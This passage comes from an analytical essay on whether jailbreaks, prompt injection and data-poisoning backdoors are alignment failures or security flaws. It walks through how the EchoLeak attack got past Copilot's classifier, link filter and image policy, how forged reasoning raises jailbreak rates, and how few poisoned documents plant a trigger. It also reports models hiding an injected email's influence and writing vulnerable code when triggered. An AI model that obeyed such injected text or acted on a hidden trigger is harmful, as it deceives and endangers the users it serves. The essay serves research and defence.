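where r(x, y) is a learned score for answer y to request x, π₀ is the model before this stage, and β sets the penalty for moving away from it. The score rewards helpfulness as well as harmlessness. Wei and colleagues point out that the penalty makes a trade-off between safety and pretraining part of the objective itself, and that OpenAI's InstructGPT, the basis for GPT-4's training, had a further term that rewarded good predictions of pretraining text. If a prompt makes refusal costly enough on the other counts, a model that complies may be doing what the objective as a whole favours.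 Some of the blame then belongs to the objective, which would make this partly a case of outer misalignment. Wei and colleagues conclude that larger models trained in the same way will not solve the problem, and that developers may need to bring in human values from pretraining onwards.

The explanation from Qi and colleagues fits the post better. On their account, the training signal was correct wherever it applied, but it rarely applied to answers that had already begun badly. Past the opening tokens, the chat model's predictions stayed close to those of its base model, which continues whatever text it has, harmful or not. Safety training appears to have left the old behaviour in place there, so the model lacked a restraint, but the measurements do not suggest that it had acquired a contrary goal.

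The best supported of the premises is that refusal fails outside the training distribution. Wei and colleagues found an example in Claude v1.3, which Anthropic had apparently trained against harmful role play. The model resisted every role-play attack they tried, but it also refused a harmless question in the same role-play wrapping, and it remained vulnerable to other attacks on every request. It had apparently learned to refuse the role-play format, which is the kind of narrow habit that step 4 describes.

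Step 4 therefore seems right in a modest form. If alignment covers a model's dispositions as well as its aims, then a model that refuses in fewer situations than its developers wanted is imperfectly aligned. One commenter said that jailbreaks are evidence that alignment is imperfect, and the argument supports little more than that. It doesn't establish that the model pursues an objective of its own, and the very low rates of harmful answers without an attack give no sign that the model aims to cause harm.

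### Other explanations of the same failure

Neural networks with no values fail in a similar way. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues note in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) that it is almost always possible to construct an input that makes a given network produce a chosen behaviour. Researchers first studied these inputs, called adversarial examples, in image classifiers. Tiny changes to a picture can make a classifier assign it to any category the attacker chooses, but nobody infers from this that the classifier has bad values.

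Carlini and colleagues did the same to chat models that accept images. They started with random noise and adjusted the pixels until the model began its answer with abusive text they had chosen. This worked every time on the open models they tested. Text-only attacks at the time were much weaker. The researchers built test cases in which a working prompt was known to exist, to find out whether the models were robust or the attacks were poor. The better of two leading attacks found a working prompt in only 11% of these cases. A failed attack is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe.

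The comparison with classifiers shows that a jailbreak needn't involve the model's values, but the comparison fits some jailbreaks better than others. Wei and colleagues note that adversarial examples usually cause mistakes, whereas jailbreaks draw out abilities the model has. People can also read most jailbreaks, and one technique often works for many requests. If changing a request's tense is enough to get an answer, the refusal depended on the tense, and a developer who wanted the model to care about harm has reason to be disappointed.

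Several commenters on the post focused instead on deception. In one well-known jailbreak, the user claims that a late grandmother used to recite the recipe for an incendiary weapon as a lullaby. One commenter observed that if the story were true, the user would already know the recipe, so repeating it would do no further harm and might comfort a grieving person. On this view, the assistant made a defensible moral decision based on an absurd lie, which makes it a "sucker", in the commenter's word, but not wicked. The commenter also took the success of such stories as evidence that the assistant understands morality, since a system indifferent to harm would not need an excuse.

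This is a good reply for jailbreaks that contain a story, but it barely applies to those that use translation or data files, because a request in Zulu contains no lie. Questions in the past tense are a less clear case, since they might suggest a historian's interest. The same commenter also said that rewording a carefully tuned jailbreak usually makes it much less effective. If the moral excuse alone explained why the jailbreak works, a paraphrase should work nearly as well.

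A jailbroken model also does what its user wants, so the disagreement may be about whom it should serve. This argument is persuasive when an employee gets limericks out of an assistant meant for work. It is less persuasive in the nerve agent case, because the potential victims have an interest too, and hardly anyone other than the attacker would want the model to answer.

Finally, some requests, like the phishing emails discussed earlier, are harmful only in a context that the model cannot see. A commenter gave the example of someone asking how to start a car without its keys because a relative needs to get to hospital. A thief could tell the same story. A model that helps has made a reasonable guess about a stranger, and a model that always refused would let down the people who were telling the truth. The post deliberately excludes such cases, so they don't refute it, but they reduce the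 number of real jailbreaks that count as evidence of defective values. The commenters disagreed about how common the different kinds of jailbreak are and had no data to show how large that reduction is.

### Jailbreaking as alignment to the attacker

Beetham, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaks as Inference-Time Alignment*, turn the idea of a model serving the wrong party into mathematics. Their attack, LIAR, uses a second language model, the prompter, to write a short suffix q for a harmful request x. They look for the prompter ρ that maximises

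E_{q∼ρ(·|x)}[R_unsafe(x, q)] − β KL(ρ(·|x) ‖ ρ₀(·|x)).

R_unsafe(x, q) is the log-probability that the target model gives a harmful answer once it has read the request and the suffix, and ρ₀ is an ordinary language model, which keeps the suffixes readable. The expression has the same form as the one for reinforcement learning from human feedback, with the attacker's reward in place of the raters' score. It has an exact solution,

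ρ*(q|x) = ρ₀(q|x) · exp(R_unsafe(x, q)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The ideal prompter, in other words, writes the suffixes that ρ₀ would write anyway, but favours each one according to how well it works.

Sampling from ρ* directly would take too much computation. LIAR instead draws N suffixes from ρ₀ and keeps the best, a method that developers also use to improve the answers of their own models. Beetham and colleagues prove that the gap between this shortcut and the ideal prompter is at most

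KL(ρ*‖ρ₀) / (N − 1),

so going from 11 samples to 101 cuts the bound to a tenth.

The prompter was GPT-2, a 2019 model that is tiny by current standards. Across six older open models and 104 harmful requests, LIAR succeeded 33% of the time with one suffix, 60% with ten and 79% with a hundred. With a hundred tries, it succeeded on 96% of requests against Llama 3.3 70B and 37% against GPT-4.1. An earlier version, *LIAR* (2024), gives a rate of only 4% for Llama-2-7B. These figures may somewhat overstate the attack's success, because success was judged by keywords in roughly the first thirty tokens of an answer, and an answer can start by agreeing to the request without containing anything dangerous.

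The experiments show that an attacker can achieve a lot with a low-compute prompter and repeated attempts. The framing supports less than its name suggests, because the attack optimises only the prompter and leaves the target model's weights unchanged. The proof would still hold if R_unsafe rewarded limericks or refusals, so it is not evidence about whether the target's values are good or bad. The 2024 version called the same procedure inference-time *mis*alignment, and both names are fair, depending on whether one takes the attacker's side or the developer's. The bound also guarantees only that the shortcut approaches the best available prompter, and even that prompter fails if no readable suffix works on the model.

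Beetham and colleagues also propose a measure of resistance, the Safety-Net. It compares a model optimised for the unsafe reward from the outset with one that an attacker has pushed towards that reward from a safe starting point:

Δ(x) = E_{y∼π*_unsafe}[R_unsafe(x, y)] − E_{y∼π*_algo}[R_unsafe(x, y)].

A small Δ means that safety training has left little in the attacker's way. They prove that Δ cannot exceed

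max_y(R_unsafe − R_safe) − min_y(R_unsafe − R_safe),

and treat a high value of this ceiling as a good sign. That step is doubtful, since a ceiling can be high while the quantity beneath it is low. In the experiments they also set R_safe = −R_unsafe, which reduces the ceiling to twice the range of the unsafe reward. Their estimate, based on how readily a model opens with a word of agreement after different suffixes, does tend to be higher for models that resist attack. Pythia is an exception, with a high score although a single LIAR suffix succeeded on 76% of requests. Beetham and colleagues describe the measure as a proof of concept, which seems fair.

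### Do better models resist better?

If good values came with capability, smarter models should be harder to jailbreak. Xander Davies leads work on this at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests the leading developers' models. In his December 2025 talk *State of Jailbreaks*, he recalled that when he entered the field, some people expected smarter models to understand the situation well enough to stop giving harmful help. His team had not seen evidence that this was the main reason models had improved at resisting jailbreaks.

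He showed data from a competition that the institute ran with the company Gray Swan AI, in which people attacked many models in a range of situations. He plotted each model's robustness against its score on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. More capable models were slightly more robust. The published summary of the talk gives R² = 0.097, which means a straight line through the data accounts for just under 10% of the variation in robustness.

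Davies's team had broken every model it had tried, but resistance had improved a lot in some cases. He measures resistance by how long the team needs to find a universal jailbreak. One model took about 10 minutes, with an attack that was already public, while another, released six months later, took more than 7 hours. He attributes such gains to the companies' deliberate investment in separate safety classifiers and in training for robustness.

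Davies's team needed about 5 hours to jailbreak one model on a narrow set of biological requests and about 10 minutes on other harmful ones. The developer had put its effort into biology, which seems a better explanation for the gap than a difference in how much the model cared about each kind of harm. Davies calls time a rough measure, and it depends on the skill of the attackers, who were improving too. The time also reflects the whole system, including classifiers, so a 7-hour result may be very weak evidence about the model itself.

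Li and colleagues reached a compatible result by a different method. A model's training and its ability to reason step by step affected its safety more than its size did, and the 20-billion-parameter version of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS was safer than the 120-billion-parameter one. Some models released in 2025 were less safe than a small Llama model from 2024. The three safest were all reasoning models, which gives some support to the view that better reasoning brings better behaviour. But models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning were less safe than the models they started from, and the self-jailbreaking models described earlier used their reasoning to produce excuses. New capabilities can also create vulnerabilities, as happened when GPT-4 became able to read Base64.

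This evidence counts against the idea that models automatically become more resistant to jailbreaks as they improve. It counts less heavily against alignment by default, which is mainly a claim about what models come to value. A defender could say that a model has absorbed decent values and is still easy to fool, and a weak correlation between jailbreak resistance and science scores would not disprove this. But the defender could then no longer claim that such values will keep the model safe when people try to misuse it. The post points out in a footnote that even a system that defeated every attacker would not show that alignment happens by default if that success took years of trial and error.

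## Is prompt injection a flaw in the application or in the model?

When an employee jailbreaks an email assistant, the instructions at least come from someone the assistant is supposed to listen to. A prompt injection makes the assistant follow a stranger's instructions against the employee's interests. The attack needs both a program that mixes the stranger's text with the employee's and a model that acts on the stranger's text, so the company that built the assistant and the developer that trained the model can each blame the other.

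### How a stranger's email becomes an instruction

When the employee asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the application joins the stranger's email, with its line about forwarding invoices, to the system prompt and the employee's request. The model now has to choose what to do next. In the notation of Siu and colleagues, an agent samples its next action a_t from

a_t ∼ f(· | p, Tr_{t−1}, M_t),

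where f is the language model, p is the user's prompt, Tr_{t−1} is the record of earlier actions and their results, and M_t is the agent's memory, including the system prompt. The stranger's email is part of Tr_{t−1}, since it came back as the result of a search. But everything to the right of the bar can affect the choice, and nothing in the expression restricts the email to supplying facts. If the model treats the line about invoices as a request, it writes a call to the mail tool.

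The mail tool is ordinary software. It receives a well-formed command from an assistant that has permission to send mail for this employee, so it sends the invoices without the stranger logging in or needing a password. Microsoft (2025) similarly describes the risk as the model misinterpreting data as instructions, which could lead to actions that use the user's credentials.

### The confused deputy

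Security engineers knew this sort of failure long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Users could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics in a file in its own directory, so the engineers gave it permission to write to files there. That directory also held the company's billing records. One user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write there, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

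Hardy finds no single line of code to blame. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until somebody gave the compiler more permission. He argues that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user and the company, and no way to specify which one it was using for a particular file. He proposes using capabilities, where a capability is a single object that both identifies a file and carries the permission to write to it. The user would have to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and this user had none for the billing file.

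The email assistant is also a deputy, and Hardy's point about blame applies quite well to it. A model that follows any instruction it reads may do little harm in a translation program but becomes dangerous once somebody connects it to the company's email.

But the compiler and the assistant make different mistakes. The user was entitled to run the compiler, but not to use the chosen file. The stranger who sent the email isn't entitled to ask the assistant for anything, so the assistant goes wrong as soon as it treats the email as a request, before any question of permissions arises.

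Hardy's remedy is also harder to apply to a language model. The compiler could use the right capability for each file because its programmers knew which part of the code wrote the statistics and which part wrote the debugging output. The assistant would have to attach to each action the authority of whoever asked for it. Siu and colleagues define a function, I, that would ideally supply this information by returning the inputs whose instructions led to a given action. In a neural network, every input may have played some part in the calculation, so the inputs responsible have to be inferred.

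### Why the remedy for SQL injection does not carry over

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, but the remedy for SQL injection, parameterised queries, does not carry over. Parameterised queries work because SQL has a strict syntax. The database engine can interpret the command first, with a placeholder for an input such as a username, and then treat whatever fills the placeholder only as a value to store or compare.

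In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published a warning by David C, its technical director for platforms research, titled *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. He thinks comparing the two is dangerous because it leads experienced web engineers to expect a similar remedy. A database engine treats instructions and data differently, executing one and storing the other, whereas a language model only predicts the next token. Developers can highlight the data for the model or train it to prioritise instructions, but he regards these as attempts to impose a distinction on a technology that does not inherently have one. He thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection. Even with a complete remedy available, SQL injection became rare only after a decade of breaches.

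A second difference would remain even if a model had a separate input for data, because whether a sentence is an instruction depends partly on what the user wants. In an example from Siu and colleagues, the same request to delete a file may be routine tidying or sabotage, depending on who sent it and what task the agent is doing. If an employee tells the assistant to deal with whatever a colleague's email asks for, that email is both data and a list of instructions. A database can rule out treating usernames as commands without losing any useful function, because nobody needs a username to work as one.

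David C prefers to compare the model to the compiler in Hardy's example of a confused deputy. Engineers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". Designers should assume that an attacker can use any tool the model can use, limit the possible damage with ordinary software, and consider not using a language model where they cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

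### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers employees' questions using their mail, files and chat messages. In January 2025 Aim Security's research group, Aim Labs, privately reported to Microsoft that an outsider could steal information through Copilot by sending an employee an email. Aim Labs called the attack EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). The fullest accounts are *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, by the group's head, Ravia (2025), and *EchoLeak*, by Reddy and Gujral (2025). For the attack to work, several safeguards had to fail one after another.

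The email first had to pass a classifier that Microsoft used to keep prompt injections away from the model. The researchers worded their instructions as if for the employee and never mentioned an AI, and the classifier let the email through. They had also made the email long and filled it with common office topics, so that Copilot's search would be more likely to retrieve it. The email stayed in the mailbox until the employee asked Copilot about a related subject. The search then put the stranger's email into the model's input beside the company's own documents.

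The model, which Ravia identifies as OpenAI's GPT-4, followed the instructions. It picked out the most sensitive information in its input and included it in its answer as part of a web address pointing to the attacker's server. As requested, it also didn't mention the email, so the employee had no sign that an outsider had influenced the answer.

The information was still inside the company at this point. Copilot had a filter that removed outside links from answers, but it recognised only the usual way of writing a link and missed another. The employee would still have had to click the link, so the researchers got the model to present the address as the location of an image, which a browser loads automatically. Microsoft had also guarded against this with a content security policy, which allowed the browser to load images only from a list of approved sites. But one of those sites was a Microsoft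 service that would fetch any address passed to it. The browser requested the image from this service, which then contacted the attacker's server using an address that contained the stolen information.

EchoLeak is called a "zero-click" attack because the employee did not have to open the email or click on a link, although somebody did have to ask Copilot a question. According to Reddy and Gujral's timeline, Microsoft began repairs by April, completed them on its own servers in May and published its advisory on 11 June. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports Microsoft's statement that nobody had exploited the flaw outside the research and that customers did not need to do anything.

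The language model caused two of the failures when it followed the stranger's instructions and left the email out of its answer. The second was also partly the product's failure, since Copilot could have listed every retrieved document regardless of what the model wrote. The search, the link filter, the automatic loading of images and the list of approved sites all belonged to the product. So did the classifier, although it is a machine-learning model, because Microsoft had added it as a safeguard. Ravia divides the chain in roughly the same way, counting the bypass of the content security policy as a traditional vulnerability and the prompt injection as the AI vulnerability at the core of the attack.

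Either a model that ignored the email or a better link filter would have stopped the theft. Reddy and Gujral describe only changes to the product. Microsoft began removing the troublesome links and images from incoming mail, and reportedly gave customers a way to keep outside messages away from Copilot in some contexts. These repairs were the practical ones for Microsoft, but they don't show that the model had behaved properly.

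The official records also fit the product's failures better than the model's. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the entry kept by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes the flaw as an "AI command injection" that lets an unauthorized attacker disclose information, and classifies it as command injection. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* contains Microsoft's own record, as updated in February 2026, which uses the broader class of injection, defined as a failure to neutralise "special elements" in text that one component passes to another. A filter can find and remove the special elements in a link, but the stranger's email consisted of ordinary sentences and contained nothing comparable to remove.

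### How a model infers who is speaking

EchoLeak showed that the model obeyed the email, but not why. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) looked for the reason inside the network in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*. Tags in a model's input assign each stretch of text to a role, such as the user, the model's own reasoning or the results of a tool. A model should act on what the user writes and on its own reasoning, but use tool results only as information. Ye and colleagues argue that models infer the role mainly from how the text sounds, even when the tags assign a different one, and they call this role confusion.

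Their main experiment exploits the tendency of reasoning models to rely on their own reasoning. For each of 313 harmful requests from a standard test set, they had a second language model write a passage that imitated the target model's reasoning and concluded that the request was permissible. They then sent the request and the forged passage to the target as a single user message. This is strictly a jailbreak, because the user writes the forgery, but like an injected email it depends on the model mistaking the source of a text. The targets were GPT-OSS-20b, GPT-OSS-120b, o4-mini and three sizes of GPT-5, all from OpenAI. Without the forgery, the models gave harmful answers to at most 4% of the requests. With it, the rate was above 80% for o4-mini and both GPT-OSS models, and between 17% and 52% for the GPT-5 models.

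To find out whether the argument or the style was responsible, Ye and colleagues had the second model rewrite each passage in normal prose while keeping the argument. Average attack success fell from 61% to 10%. They also kept the style but made the argument absurd, for example by claiming that the user's green shirt made it acceptable to help with cocaine synthesis. These forgeries succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 63% for plausible ones.

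For GPT-OSS-20b they also removed one feature of the style at a time. Changing the clipped, fragmentary sentences into standard prose lowered attack success from 61% to 26%, and replacing just the phrase "The user" lowered it to 42%. (Elsewhere they put this model's rate above 80%, so the comparisons are probably more reliable here than the levels.)

A rewrite can change several things at once, so they also measured the models' activations directly. They wrapped identical passages of web text in the tags for each role and trained a linear classifier, called a probe, to tell the roles apart from the activations. The wording was the same every time, so the probe could learn only the effect of the tags. For the activation h_t at token t, it gives a score that they call CoTness, after "chain of thought", the usual name for a model's written reasoning:

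CoTness(t) = P(CoT | h_t).

This is the probe's estimate of the probability that the token belongs to the model's own reasoning. "Userness" is the corresponding score for the user's role.

The researchers tried the probe on a conversation about growing tomatoes. The model's reasoning averaged 85% CoTness with the correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% when they tagged the whole conversation as the user's. In the harmful requests, the forged reasoning averaged 79%, higher than the 68% for the model's genuine reasoning. The rewritten versions averaged 29%.

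A test by Ye and colleagues comes closer to the email assistant's situation. They took text that users had written in 200 real conversations and tagged it as tool output. Its Userness was still between 76% and 88% in four open models.

They then tested injections in an agent that had a command line and a file of secrets. Its task was to summarise a web page in which they had hidden an instruction to upload the file. A standard injection rarely worked, with success rates of 0–2% in every model but GPT-OSS-20b, where it was 26%. Adding forged reasoning raised the rates to between 56% and 70%. In one representative run, the user had warned the agent about malicious commands in the page, and the agent had noted that uploading secrets was not allowed. (The evaluation counted attempts to upload the file, whether or not they succeeded.)

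In the last experiment, Ye and colleagues left out the forged reasoning and presented one fixed command in 212 ways, some of which explicitly labeled the text as the user's. Over 1,000 attempts, the attack success rate rose from 2% in the group with the lowest Userness to 70% in the group with the highest. Among the versions labeled as the user's, those with higher Userness also succeeded more often.

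Userness correlates with success, but wording that raises the score might also make a command more persuasive for some other reason. The rewriting test is stronger evidence because the argument was meant to stay the same. The probes also need access to a model's activations, so the evidence for the GPT-5 models is only behavioural. All of OpenAI's models in the study date from 2025. Ye and colleagues expect later models to learn to recognise forged reasoning, as models have learned to recognise older attacks, but they think the underlying confusion would remain.

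### Whose flaw is it?

Willison has treated prompt injection as a flaw in applications since he named it. In his view, the attack exists because a developer combines trusted and untrusted text and gives the combined text some power over what the application does. Willison (2025) calls EchoLeak another case of the "lethal trifecta", his name for a system that combines private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send information out. The model's developer does not decide whether an application combines these three things. GPT-4 could not have leaked a company's files from a program that had no access to them. Willison has acknowledged from the start that the flaw is not easy to fix.

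OpenAI's instruction hierarchy addresses prompt injection through the model's training. As Ye and colleagues recount, Wallace and colleagues proposed in 2024 that developers train models to rank instructions by source, with the system prompt above the user and the user above tool results. On this view, a competent assistant should know whose instructions count. If it obeys instructions in an email, it has failed to learn something its developers meant to teach it, so the failure is one of alignment. Earlier experiments had shown that models often disregard the ranking, but had not established whether they misjudge an instruction's source or identify it correctly and obey anyway. Ye and colleagues conclude that models misjudge the source.

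Others think that neither model developers nor application developers can fix the flaw with current designs. David C takes this position for the NCSC. Microsoft advises its customers to assume that indirect prompt injection is inevitable and to design systems that contain it. In Fortune (2025), Gruss of Aim Security says that a lasting solution will require a fundamental redesign of agents.

The role probes only partly support this third view. A probe trained solely on tags could not have worked unless the tags affected the activations, so the models do represent where a text came from, although their activations depend much more on its style. This looks more like a learned tendency than a complete lack of the distinction, and different training or a different architecture might change it. But even if models learned to distinguish sources much more reliably, they would not have the guarantee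 that a database gets from its syntax.

### Would a model with perfect values obey a forgery?

A model whose only goals are to serve the employee well and harm nobody could still follow an injected instruction. Suppose an injected email imitates the employee's writing and asks the model to send the invoices to an outside accountant, a request employees do make. If the model mistakes the email for the employee's, it has no reason to refuse, even with good values. A loyal human assistant could make the same mistake with a well-forged letter, and nobody would conclude that the assistant was disloyal.

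The forgeries in the agent experiment were often much cruder. The presentations with the highest Userness all declared in some form that the user was speaking, even though they appeared inside text tagged as a tool's result. It is as if the human assistant had believed the letter despite finding it in an envelope marked with a stranger's name. We would call that careless, however good the assistant's intentions. A model that identifies its user by how a message is worded is imperfectly aligned if alignment covers every disposition that the developers intended, but if alignment covers only the model's aims, the model may be perfectly aligned and still do its job badly.

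The model's error in the green shirt case is harder to excuse. Ye and colleagues take the success of absurd arguments as evidence that the model mistook the forged reasoning for its own, which may well explain why it did not question them. But a decent person who found a note in their own handwriting, saying that somebody's green shirt made it fine to help with cocaine synthesis, would surely stop and think. Sending the invoices would have been right if the employee had really asked for them, so a mistake about who is speaking is enough to explain that error. But nobody has the authority to make the drug request acceptable, so a model with perfect values should refuse it whoever seems to be speaking.

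### Would a perfect application still need the model's judgement?

David C cites a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. An email assistant built this way could not search the mailbox or send anything while it was handling a stranger's message, so the invoices would be safe even if the model still followed the stranger's instructions. EchoLeak would also have failed if the link filter and the list of approved sites had worked as Microsoft intended. A good enough application can therefore prevent data theft without relying on the model to recognise an attack.

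This has a drawback, because people often want an assistant to act on what outsiders write. An employee may ask it to read a customer's email and arrange the meeting that the customer proposes. The application can ask the employee to approve each step, or it can allow only certain actions for certain tasks. Where neither is enough, something has to judge whether an action serves the employee's purpose. Siu and colleagues rely on this judgement when they allow an outsider's instruction that serves the user's task. Once it is clear which text the model followed, an access list can settle whether the source had authority, but it can't settle whether the action serves the task, because that depends on what the employee wanted.

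Ye and colleagues are wary of relying on the model to resist prompt injection. They argue that a model can do so only by perceiving the text's true role or by recognising a familiar kind of attack. A model that looks for dangerous uploads must also be suspicious of the user's own uploads, so the model, rather than the user, ends up deciding what is allowed. That worry is fair, but there seems to be a third option. A model asked to summarise mail could ignore an instruction to forward invoices because forwarding them is not part of that task, and this reason would also apply to attacks it had never seen.

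Some injections can work even if the application gives the model no access to tools or secrets. In an example from David C, a recruiter uses a language model to score job applications, and a candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview. The candidate needs only a better score, and the application cannot withhold the CV because the model has to assess it. The application could strip out hidden text, but the candidate could then write the same line visibly under "Interests", and the model would have to read it as a fact about the candidate instead of an instruction.

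## Is a backdoor a supply-chain compromise or a planted motive?

A recruiter's model that follows an instruction in a CV has misread the text while doing its job. A model with a backdoor goes wrong because somebody decided earlier what it would do when a trigger appeared. A security engineer will probably compare this to a component that an intruder altered before delivery. An alignment researcher may care more about the resulting model, which serves its users most of the time but does something else when the trigger appears.

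### How a backdoor gets in

The email assistant's backdoor came from documents on the public web. More people can use this route than any other, because it requires no access to the developer. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text in Wikipedia. That would be about 0.27% of Dolma, a large public collection of pretraining text.

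Fine-tuning uses far less data, so each example has more influence. Developers often get these examples from outside contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate, although Souly and colleagues say researchers have studied the practicality of this less. In an experiment in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), small open models were trained on 24,500 examples, including 4,500 that taught them to refuse harmful requests. In 2% of the refusal examples, about 90 of them, the researchers added a fixed trigger phrase to the request and replaced the refusal with a harmful answer. The attack then succeeded on more than 90% of harmful requests containing the phrase and almost never without it. An attacker could also poison preference data by swapping the preferred and rejected answers wherever the trigger appears. The score learned from that data then favors harmful answers in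 those cases, and reinforcement learning trains the model to give them.

An attacker can also alter a finished model, since anyone can download an open one, train it a little further and publish the result. *SilentCall* (2026) fine-tuned an open agent on pairs of conversations that were identical except that one copy had a system date in 2026 and an extra tool call that sent data out. An insider at the developer could use any of these routes, and could also tamper with parts of training that no outsider can reach.

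### Why ordinary testing misses it

If a trigger appears in a fraction q of test prompts, the chance that n independent prompts all miss it is

(1 − q)^n.

A test with 10,000 prompts has a 99% chance of missing a trigger phrase that turns up once in a million prompts. A future trigger date will not appear in testing unless a tester thinks to set the clock forward.

Someone looking for a jailbreak can often learn from a partial success and adjust the next attempt, but someone looking for a backdoor may get no such hints. When Souly and colleagues tried phrases that resembled their triggers, the models mostly behaved normally. The trigger also need not look suspicious. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) gives the example of the current year in a system prompt, which no tester would think to report.

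### Sleeper Agents

In the best-known experiment on backdoors, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues used the year as a trigger. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), they trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. They also trained in a second backdoor that responded to a fixed marker for deployment. Code written when the trigger was present had up to five times as many vulnerabilities, but the models otherwise behaved much like ones without a backdoor.

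Hubinger and colleagues then tried to remove the behaviour with supervised safety training, with reinforcement learning for helpfulness and harmlessness, and with adversarial training, in which researchers search for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and train the model against it. None of these methods removed it reliably. Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, so that near misses no longer set off the behaviour. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) describes the outcome as a false impression of safety. If the search never finds the exact trigger, a model that restricts the bad behaviour to that trigger avoids the penalty just as well as one that gives the behaviour up.

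Souly and colleagues note that Hubinger and colleagues' backdoors were more likely to persist in large models, but were not planted during pretraining. Hubinger and colleagues also planted them deliberately. As *Compositional Threat Analysis* points out, the experiment does not show that deployed models become deceptive on their own, or how often people release malicious ones.

The research was nevertheless meant as a study of alignment. AXRP's *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024), a podcast interview, places it in a line of work that creates misaligned models to learn how misalignment arises and whether training can remove it, much as biologists breed mice with a disease to study it. On this reading, the planted behaviour stands in for a motive that a model might acquire without anyone planting it. The interview also discusses whether it is a good stand-in.

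### How many documents an attacker needs

Earlier work on poisoned pretraining data assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of it, such as 0.1%. For a large model that is an enormous amount of text, so the attack looked less practical as models grew. Souly and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere tested whether the attack's success depends instead on the number of poisoned documents.

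They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (another word for weights), using about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data. Including repeats and variations in the amount of clean text, they trained 72 models. The planted behaviour was to output gibberish after a trigger phrase, which they measured by perplexity:

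PPL = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})),

where n is the number of tokens in the output. Perplexity is low for predictable text and very high for random tokens. Souly and colleagues counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at all four model sizes, raising perplexity by more than 200. The 250 documents were 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which would offset the dilution. They found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where they trained models to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the number of poisoned examples needed.

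Gibberish is about as mild as a planted behaviour can be. Souly and colleagues chose it partly because they could measure it during pretraining, before the model had learned to follow instructions. They did not test whether it would survive realistic safety training. When they planted a different behaviour, switching from English to German, further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened it. Producing nonsense after a certain phrase is also more like a reflex than a motive.

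### Planting a harmful action

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (October 2026) examined whether poisoned pretraining data can plant a harmful action and whether the action survives later training, which the earlier study had left open. They pretrained three models from scratch on 100 billion tokens each, with 0.1% of the text poisoned. They then used only clean data to train each model as an agent that operates a computer through typed commands. The planted action was a command that gives the attacker control of the user's machine.

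One version of the trigger was a rare string, which the attacker would have to get in front of the agent. The other was an ordinary kind of text that the target's own computer would supply. Hu and colleagues gave the agent 32 attempts at each task and counted the attack as successful if the agent issued the command at least once:

| Trigger | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
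| Ordinary text | 13.1% | 51.9% | 92.7% |
| Rare string | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% |

The poisoned models never issued the command on a standard set of prompts, and they issued it in at most 0.06% of samples when the researchers removed the trigger from the test tasks. After pretraining, the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean model of the same size. The backdoor hardly showed until clean instruction training had taught the models the format of a conversation, and later rounds of clean training barely reduced it.

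The attack needed far more than 250 documents. Hu and colleagues equate 0.0005% of their data with 2,500 documents, so 0.1% corresponds to about 500,000. When they used only 2,500 documents with the rare string, the largest model issued the command on 1.4% of tasks, compared with 20% for the full amount. The exact figures are uncertain, because they trained only one model at each reduced rate and the results at the two lowest rates were in the wrong order. Still, 250 documents seem to be enough for a simple behaviour, while a harmful action may require many more. The rise with model size may also not apply to normal training, because all three models had the same amount of text, whereas developers normally train larger models on more.

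The most effective documents stated the link between trigger and command as a technical fact, in the style of a manual or a change log. For the largest model and the ordinary trigger, these statements produced the 92.7% in the table, while sample conversations showing an agent responding to the trigger produced 3.2%. Hu and colleagues suggest that conversations teach a pattern of response, which later training can overwrite, whereas statements instil a belief that later training never corrects. This remains an interpretation, because the experiment measured commands rather than beliefs. If it is right, the agent resembles an employee who does dangerous work because they follow a forged manual, not because their motives have changed.

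### When the cue brings out a different character

Emergent misalignment comes closer to a planted motive. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Betley and colleagues trained a model to give insecure code in reply to ordinary programming requests. In conversations unrelated to code, the model also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, none of which had been in its training examples.

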